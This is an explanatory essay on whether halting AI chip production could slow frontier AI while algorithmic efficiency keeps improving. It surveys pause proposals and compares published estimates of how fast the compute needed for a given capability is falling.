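# Can a Halt to AI Chip Production Hold While Algorithms Keep Improving?

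## What would a halt to chip production freeze, and what would it leave free?

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Companies build their most capable AI systems by running tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for months, and very few firms can make the chips. Some people who want to slow or stop AI development have therefore proposed halting chip production. A production halt would stop the manufacture of new AI chips but leave existing chips, and research done on them, unrestricted.

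A halt to chip production would not necessarily stop AI progress. Supporters of a halt point out that developers have used growing amounts of computing power for successive models. Critics reply that researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so developers could keep building better models for years with a fixed stock of chips.

Both camps measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second in the number format usual for training. Developers use chips for both training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the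 model does well on its training material. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

Training a leading model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a single cluster of a few chips can run a frontier model once it exists. Serving millions of customers takes many such clusters. This gap between training and running a model explains why most proposals target training,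 and why their supporters think a limit on hardware would be effective.

### The proposals

The idea of slowing software by restricting chip factories is older than today's language models. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argued that regulating the factories worldwide could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole brain on a computer, because emulation would need huge numbers of cheap processors. Current proposals start from the same observation that chip production depends on a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Those machines depend on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips by PauseAI's count.

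The proposal closest to a pure production halt is Knaan Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026). He would end all production and sale of new AI chips meant for training clusters in data centres, using export controls on lithography equipment and agreements with the chip makers. Existing clusters would keep running. He targets production because it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab" (a fab is a chip factory). He expects the size of training runs to level off without new hardware, and expects the shortage to affect open-source projects, which rely on buying chips as a commodity, more than the big laboratories. The post is a draft that Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, published to collect objections, and it is useful here because it states the position plainly. He lists gains in algorithmic efficiency and the existing stockpile of chips among the things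 that could defeat his plan, and calls the moratorium necessary but "maybe not a sufficient" measure.

A group of more than two dozen researchers published a different design, the "hardwired pause", in October 2026. Three of its members, all Berkeley professors, summarise it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but would continue making inference-only chips, some of them with the weights of one approved model built into the circuits. As these came into service, governments would phase out the older training-capable chips. The phase-out matters because the new chips would take over serving customers, which would free any remaining old ones for training.

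Others would control more than production. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants governments to "systematically dismantle" the supply chain, including the AI chips that already exist, and to compensate the chips' owners. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats stopping production as the simple part and pairs it with monitoring of existing chips and legal bans on research into better algorithms. The page presents these measures as first sketches for experts to improve. PauseAI's "pause button" is mostly a system of licences and tracking, under which manufacture could continue. Chips would need permission to run beyond a set amount, and governments would enforce this through the narrow points of the supply chain.

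A moratorium on data centres would restrict the installation of chips but not their manufacture. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for one on data-centre construction, for reasons broader than controlling training runs. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he asks how the country can rush ahead when AI could displace tens of millions of workers. During such a moratorium, factories would keep shipping chips, and buyers could install them in finished buildings, send them to other countries or store them. Acting too far up the supply chain would also let chip production continue for a time. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage* concedes that if the European Union banned exports of lithography machines, factories could keep making chips for a while with the machines they already had.

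### The flow of new chips and the installed base

A halt to chip production would stop the supply of new AI chips but leave the installed base, which is all the AI chips already made and usable on the day production stops. A developer could still train any model it could have trained before the halt, and could repeat a run of that size every few months. But the total number of chips would stop growing, so no developer could plan to double the chips in its training run the following year unless others gave up some of theirs.

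The stock of working chips would also shrink slowly, because chips fail and without production there would be no replacements. How fast it shrank would depend on how long the chips last and how carefully their owners treat them.

A pause on AI development, which several company leaders called for in September 2026, would slow the training of the next models while current models went on serving customers, as analysts explained in the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way governments could enforce such a pause, by requiring companies to spend all of their compute on inference. That rule would restrict how companies use their chips, but not how many they buy. A production halt would limit only the number of chips that exist, so a company could respond by moving chips from serving customers to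 training.

### Five factors, two of them fixed

What remains free is easier to see once the computing behind a model is split into its parts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in its Gradient Updates newsletter that researchers often define effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Physical compute is itself a product of how many chips there are, how fast they are, how much of their capacity goes to the task, and for how long. Written out:

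effective compute = installed chips × speed × share of chips used × time × algorithmic efficiency

The last factor, algorithmic efficiency, is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Better methods and better data both raise it. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

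| Factor | What it measures | Under a production halt |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | AI chips made and usable | Cannot rise; falls as chips fail |
| Speed | FLOP per second that each chip can perform | Cannot rise, since nobody makes faster chips |
| Share of chips used | Part of the total capacity at work on the task | Free, up to 100% |
| Time | Length of the run | Free, for as long as the developer will wait |
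| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability obtained per FLOP, against a reference date | Free, with an unknown ceiling |

Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips of H100 speed, about 10^15 FLOP per second each, for one 90-day training run, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they work at 40% of their rated speed. The run then performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company's researchers then find methods that reach any given capability with a third of the compute, the same chips still perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, but the result is what 30,000 chips would have produced with the old methods. The run's effective compute is now about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

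The factors multiply, so moderate gains in several of them produce a large total gain. If the company also doubles the run to 180 days and writes software that raises the chips from 40% to 60% of their rated speed, it gains another factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Combined with the tripled efficiency, that is a ninefold gain, so the same chips can do what would have taken 90,000 chips before. The three free factors differ in how far they can increase. Chips cannot exceed their full capacity, and a four-year run would probably be overtaken by one that started later with better methods. Only algorithmic efficiency could sustain growth for long, so the dispute over production halts is mostly about algorithms.

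The identity treats a gain in efficiency as one number, as if a new method saved the same fraction of compute in small and huge runs. Epoch AI warns that this is oversimplified, since some methods save a larger fraction as runs get bigger. A method that triples efficiency at one size may only double it at another.

The other complication is that a saving can make an existing capability cheaper (catch-up progress) without raising the best capability that a given budget can reach (frontier progress). In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one and reaches the larger model's level, or close to it, at a fraction of the cost. This does not by itself produce frontier progress, because somebody must first have trained the larger model. Under a production halt, catch-up progress would spread existing capabilities to owners of fewer chips, so anyone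 who fears misuse by small groups has reason to watch it. Frontier progress would decide whether new capabilities appeared at all, and it is the kind to watch for those who fear systems more capable than any that exist now.

### The erosion argument

The main objection to relying on hardware is that changes in the factors left free will eventually undo the effect of fixing the others. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument about compute limits in general. As training grows more efficient, he argues, developers can train a dangerous model with less compute, and eventually on clusters too small for governments to monitor. At the extreme, if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, governing AI through its hardware would probably be infeasible. Applied to a production halt, the argument has three premises and two conclusions, and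 people who study the subject dispute all five.

1. Algorithmic efficiency is rising fast. Epoch AI's newsletter offers a best guess of about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. The range is that wide because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and because models can improve on the standard tests faster than they improve at real work.

2. Efficiency would go on rising without new chips. A halt closes factories, and the people, papers and code behind better algorithms stay where they are. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and those chips would now be scarce. Much of the measured progress may also come from a few methods that pay off more as training runs grow. If so, runs that stopped growing would take part of the progress in efficiency down with them.

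3. Developers can use the existing chips more fully. They can run them for longer, move them from customers to training, or join several data centres in one run. They can also let finished models work longer on each question, and Knaan Harpaz admits that if this kind of improvement continues on ordinary hardware, a moratorium may not reach it at all. On the other side, chips that serve customers earn money which their owners would be slow to give up, and the links between data centres are much slower than those inside them.

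4. Effective compute therefore passes any fixed danger level in time. The danger level is the amount of effective compute with which a developer could train a model that has some dangerous capability. This step needs more than continued growth. Suppose that efficiency doubled in the first year of a halt, rose by half in the second and by a quarter in the third, with each year's percentage gain half of the last. It would grow forever and never reach five times its starting value. The step also needs a danger level that lies within reach, and Barnett himself says that nobody currently knows what capabilities a system will have before someone trains it.

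5. Limits on hardware alone therefore give delay and not a stop. Barnett concludes that governments would likely need some restrictions on research as well if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. The Berkeley professors think a pause could last a decade or more, depending among other things on how fast training efficiency improves. Their figure does not carry over to a production halt, because they would also take the old chips out of service. Knaan Harpaz accepts that a moratorium only "slows and caps the frontier" and wants it anyway, since he thinks that research on making AI safe badly needs the time and could go on for years with the chips that exist. For him a long delay is most of what a halt is for, so the size of the delay matters more than whether it ends.

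## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The erosion argument depends on algorithmic efficiency rising quickly. Researchers can't measure efficiency directly, so they infer it from released models by comparing how much training compute a given capability required in different years. Published estimates of the improvement range from under 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread is measurement error, and the rest arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities.

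### Two ways of measuring

The more direct approach is to fix a capability level and watch the cost of reaching it. A researcher picks a score on a benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models, and lists the models that reached it. She keeps only those that took less training compute than every earlier one, and fits a line through them. Suppose four invented models all reach the same score:

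| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm (base 10) | Cheapest so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 10^24 | 24.0 | Yes |
| B | January 2024 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 23.4 | Yes |
| C | July 2024 | 6 × 10^23 | 23.8 | No |
| D | January 2025 | 10^23 | 23.0 | Yes |

The fit leaves out model C because B had already reached the score with less compute. The best straight line through A, B and D falls by 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, every year. A halving is a fall of 0.301 (the logarithm of 2) on that scale, so it takes 0.301 / 0.5 = 0.6 years, or about seven months. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor R over t years, the annual factor is R^(1/t). The number of halvings a year is log2(R) / t, the same conversion that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses for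 efficiency doublings.

With so few points, one wrong number changes the result a lot. If model A had really taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation would give 5.5× a year. Short gaps between releases can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Projecting that gain over a full year gives an implausible 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

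The other approach uses all the models for which data exist, including those that set no record. It starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past models that predicts performance from the resources spent on training, and adds a term for time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, developed the method for image recognition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried it over to text. Their starting point was this law:

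L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A 2023 model can therefore beat a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and the fit shows by how much. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add. If effective model size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

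A simpler version of the scaling-law method is easier to follow:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by scaling up an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on some capability scale, and of two models trained with the same compute, the one released a year later scores 5 points higher. The newer recipe is then equivalent to half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.2× the compute. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points, the same gap would mean that efficiency had risen 10× in the year. The estimated efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on k, and researchers have little data from which to estimate k.

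### The estimates

The first well-known figure comes from image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained popular open-source image classifiers and found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year.

Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a fall of 2.7× a year, which most writers round to 3×. Their first version gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which used updated data, gave a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training,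 the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its range of 2–6× from research published in 2024.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and applied the simpler formula above. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Their central estimate is 6× a year. When they followed the models with the best recipes, whether or not they were the most capable, they got 9×. Two alternative methods gave 10× and 20×.

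*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the "time horizon" developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. On this measure, the paper estimates efficiency gains of around 3.5× a year, in line with the older estimate.

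In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Aaron Scher reached much higher estimates by holding capability fixed. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, he tracked how quickly the least compute used to reach it fell. The median decline was 16× a year. An average weighted by his confidence in each level was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. He forecast a lower rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

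Two newer measurements came out in early 2026. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of training compute from field-wide progress and company-specific advantages. Field-wide progress raised effective compute 7.5-fold between the study's first and last periods, or about 3.5× a year measured between the midpoints of those periods.

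In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) studied a public competition in which programmers race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s. Each record is fully documented, so he could estimate the FLOP it took. Compared with the original GPT-2 of 2019, compute efficiency improved 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed, and about 2.2× a year with rough allowances for better data.

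| Estimate | Models from | Training covered | Method | Gain per year | Halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image classifiers | Fixed level | 1.7× | 16 months | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Scaling law | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | To 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Scaling law | 6× | 4.6 months | 1–50× |
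| The same, by regression | To 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Scaling law | 20× | 2.8 months | 7–40× (95%) |
| The same, by direct observation | To 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fixed level | 10× | 3.6 months | 2–400× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3–3.5× | 7 months | 2–40× (95%) |
| Scher for MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fixed level | 16× | 3 months | – |
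| The same, weighted | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fixed level | 57× | 2 months | – |
| The same, his forecast | Following year | Pre- and post-training | Judgement | 20× | 2.8 months | 2–200× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Regression | 3.5× | 7 months | – |
| Gundlach, fixed data | 2019–2026 | Pre-training, small model | Competition records | 1.6× | 18 months | – |
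| Epoch AI, best guess | Early 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10× | 3.6 months | 2–50× (80%) |

The best guess of 10× in the last row comes from a February 2026 review for Epoch AI by Anson Ho, the first author of both papers by Ho and colleagues. It is his judgement of the literature, adjusted upwards for post-training, and he says it might change from one day to the next. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, has no later estimate of the rate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) took the rate for an economic model of AI research from the existing literature and found that sources differ by an order of magnitude.

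### Why the estimates differ

Because companies publish so few compute figures, the main result of Ho and colleagues (2025) rests on only twelve Llama models, four in each of three families. The first two families imply yearly reductions of 5× and 4× in the compute needed for a given capability, but Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and kept Llama 3.1 because they had no strong reason to drop it.

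A larger sample adds another problem, because companies differ in how well they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of each FLOP as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If an early model in the data comes from a weak developer and a later one from a strong developer, the gap between the two companies looks like progress over time. The reverse order hides real progress. Parker Whitfill raised this objection to one of Ho's own papers, which assumes that all laboratories use compute equally well at any given date. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and calls the objection a potentially devastating rebuttal.

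Compute and software also grew together, with models getting both larger and better designed every year, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate their effects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates may credit software with gains that came from growing compute, or that only growing compute made possible. Ho and colleagues used model families to avoid this problem, since the recipe stays the same within a family, but this left them with a very small sample.

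Post-training can bias the figures in either direction. Studies that measure loss on ordinary text understate total progress because they leave out the benefits of post-training. A study that uses benchmark scores includes those benefits, but it overstates progress if it counts only pre-training compute. Scher thinks this overstatement is small in his data, because he believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models. There is no good estimate of the rate for post-training alone. The review for Epoch AI lists individual techniques worth 5× to 30× each, and puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10× on two science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has published a figure of 3× a year, which it describes as informal and does not derive.

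Benchmark scores can also overstate progress, because developers train models to do well on well-known tests and test questions leak into training data. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more doubt about fast rates, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Objections to the 60× figure

Scher described his post as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. One commenter argued that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Both had reached high scores by using very large amounts of compute, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim but said that such a large drop from removing two models was a sign that the result was fragile.

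The same reader thought that the spread of results discredited the method. The slopes ran from 1.15× a year to about 30,000×, and higher still in one version, depending on the capability level and on which compute estimates Scher included. Scher replied that the spread was a reason to distrust any particular number, and that he had made his own forecast lower and very wide for that reason. He had changed his mind because most of the slopes were well above the 3× he had previously believed. That answer is reasonable, but even random errors in the compute estimates would bias his method towards fast progress, because it picks the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level and so favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Scher concedes this in his list of limitations.

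Other objections concerned what the index measures. Later models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to inference. Scher accepted the point about benchmarks, but he counts reasoning as a real algorithmic advance and argues that inference is cheap compared with what a malicious group could spend. His critic replied that the cost of inference does matter for the hardest tasks now worth paying for. The data also left out many closed models, and some of the older scores were estimates. When Scher used only models released from July 2024 onwards, for which estimated scores are rarer, his median was still about 17×.

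Scher and his critic then each forecast how much less compute it would take to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model a year later. Scher expected a 20-fold drop and his critic about a 13-fold one. The critic thought benchmark scores would exaggerate the true gain, but agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress.

### Frontier and catch-up progress

Scher measured catch-up progress and says his figures do not cover frontier progress. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because both the first model and the later models that matched it with less compute exist. To measure frontier progress, a researcher has to know what the best methods of an earlier year would have achieved with far more compute, and usually nobody ran that experiment.

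Catch-up tends to be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and often how the leader got there. They can also distil the leader's model, using it as a teacher for a smaller student model that skips much of the compute-intensive learning from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example described in the review for Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. Counted the usual way, that is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

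Distillation cannot raise the frontier by itself, but it helps in smaller ways. A strong model can write or check training material for its successor, and Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues (2025) left distilled models out of their main estimate to isolate the link between a model's own compute and its capability. Scher objects that this makes no sense for catch-up, since followers will use whatever models exist. Excluding distilled models suits Ho's purpose, and including them suits Scher's. But a follower needs access to the teacher model, and companies can restrict it. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models.

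In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold from January 2023. It fell about 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. At the top of the same test, however, training compute explains 80–90% of performance, and its growth alone could account for the whole improvement in the best score. Compute's share is so large because the training compute of the top-scoring models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while shared algorithmic efficiency rose 7.5-fold. A production halt would stop most of that growth in compute, leaving the gain in efficiency.

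Ho and colleagues (2025) give a rough estimate of how much progress would continue if training compute stopped growing. On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, a little less than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They calculate that with training compute held constant, better algorithms and data would have added around 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate, the best models would improve at slightly more than half their previous rate. This assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same rate when training runs no longer grew, which cannot be tested with the historical data.

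Ho and colleagues (2025) and Whitfill and colleagues give the estimates most relevant to frontier progress, and so to when new dangers could appear under a production halt. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by roughly 3× to 6× a year, though both estimates probably miss part of the gain from post-training. For catch-up progress, which governs the spread of capabilities to Barnett's small, unmonitored clusters, 10× to 20× a year is a fair reading of recent data. Barnett's range of 3× to 60× a year mixes the two kinds of progress.

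The difference between these rates is large in practice. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed. If the compute requirement fell a hundredfold, about 320 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. That fall would take a little over four years at 3× a year, two years at 10× and about eighteen months at 20×.

A production halt might slow catch-up indirectly. Steven Byrnes, a researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that many claims about efficiency are inflated. He points out that small models keep improving because the models they learn from keep improving. If the largest models improved more slowly, followers would have less to copy.

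### Better methods or better data

The rates in the table are hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, the design that most language models have used since 2018. Ho finds a millionfold gain from new algorithms implausible. He thinks that better data accounts for most of the gain, and that some of the rest comes from methods whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run.

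Drawing on experience in the field, Millidge (2025) attributes most algorithmic progress to better data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He counts few purely algorithmic changes that had a massive effect in the preceding three years. The main one he names is training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which depends on having good problems. In the same period, developers went from raw web pages to filtered text, and then to synthetic text generated by other models for a particular purpose. Their spending fits this account. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and according to Ho's review, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

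Experiments with small models support a milder version of this claim. An article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compares improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the more recent OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets since 2019. The early dataset held about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 the public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick out the useful pages. Data made the larger difference in these experiments, though the article calls it naive to conclude that the work on model design hardly mattered.

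Gundlach doubts that better text is the main source of the gains. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained on a curated set of educational pages and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense with less than a third as many tokens, and the smallest with about a tenth. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which wastes compute, and had probably chosen a poor balance between model size and data. After allowing for both, Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at 2× to 4× over the whole period. He is more willing to credit data for progress on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

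OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that 6× of this came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the chips and 8× from better data. He says he is not an expert in the area, and these are guesses meant to test whether such factors could explain the total. Without the hardware factor, they leave a gain of about 1.9× a year, close to Gundlach's figure and far below the estimates from recent benchmarks.

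Part of the gap between the older and newer estimates may come from what each study measures. In 2024, Ho and colleagues measured progress by how well models predict a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Better training data does little to improve those predictions, but it can raise scores on reasoning tests a good deal. The newer estimates mostly use such tests, so they include gains from data that the older one largely missed. Data cannot be the whole explanation, however. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

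If data does drive much of the gain, a production halt would do little to restrict that source of progress. Companies could keep paying experts to write and check training material without buying more chips, though generating synthetic data would use some of their existing ones. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little, and judged better data the more likely explanation.

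## Would efficiency keep improving if training runs stopped growing?

Published rates of efficiency improvement cover a period when developers were also making their training runs several times larger each year. If part of the measured gain came from larger runs rather than new ideas, a production halt would end that part.

Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could not test this with their records of released models, because they had too few starting models across a wide enough range of compute. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers compare old and new methods by training models of several sizes with each.

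### How one invention can look like steady progress

Researchers compare two methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's compute would need to grow to match the newer method's performance. Most studies report it as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute, f(C), where the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C / f(C).

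Suppose that the loss of two invented methods falls with training compute like this:

old method: L = E + K / C^0.06

new method: L = E + K / C^0.08

C is training compute in units of 10^15 FLOP, and K is a constant. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents set how steeply the loss falls as runs grow. At 10^15 FLOP, where C is 1, both methods do equally well. In larger runs the new method needs only C^0.75 to match the old method's C, because (C^0.75)^0.08 = C^0.06. The gain is therefore f(C) = C / C^0.75 = C^0.25, which rises with the size of the run:

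| Run with the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1× |
| 10^18 | 10^19 | 10× |
| 10^21 | 10^23 | 100× |
| 10^24 | 10^27 | 1,000× |

Suppose a laboratory adopted the new method at 10^15 FLOP and then made its runs ten times larger every year. Its efficiency, measured against the old method, would grow about 2.2× a year (the cube root of ten). This would look like steady algorithmic progress, although nobody had invented anything since the first year. If the laboratory stopped enlarging its runs at 10^21 FLOP, it would keep the 100× gain, but its efficiency would stop improving until somebody invented another method.

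If the two exponents were equal and only K differed, the gain would be the same at every size, so it wouldn't depend on whether runs grew. The effect of a production halt on efficiency therefore depends partly on which kind of invention produced the historical gains.

### Rebuilding a decade of gains

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retrained the model. In each of these ablations, they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all the versions could reach.

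No single component made much difference to efficiency. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and moving it earlier in each layer raised efficiency 1.87×. A better rule for updating the weights raised it 1.67×, and a newer way of encoding word order raised it 1.44×. Most of the other components had a smaller effect.

The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, they measured a 1.33× loss of efficiency, compared with the 3.55× predicted from the separate results. They then compared the modern transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the dominant design for language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. The measured gain was 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate improvements gives 21.7×. They attribute these differences to the parts of a model being suited to one another, so that putting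 one old part into a new design does more harm than going back to the old design altogether.

Adding estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76×. The historical estimate was 290 times as large.

They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether scale could fill the gap. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM, −0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and −0.093 for the modern one. Six years of refinements to the transformer barely changed the exponent, far less than the switch from LSTMs did. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a lower loss.

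Gundlach and colleagues found that one other change, the switch from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling, also improves efficiency more in larger runs. Kaplan scaling, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and which is named after their paper's first author, is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that developers following this rule were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas and did not train models to measure it.

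For the largest training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in their data, they reconstruct the total like this:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6× | No, by assumption or measurement |
| Combined | About 3,360× | |

Gundlach and colleagues compare each change's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. A factor of 100 therefore counts twice as much as a factor of 10. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, including 72% from the transformer alone. The reconstruction gives 2.1× a year and falls short of the historical estimate by a factor of 6.5.

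The rate of improvement also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2×. Developers would enter a production halt with today's methods, so a rate measured against LSTMs is weak evidence of how fast they would improve from there.

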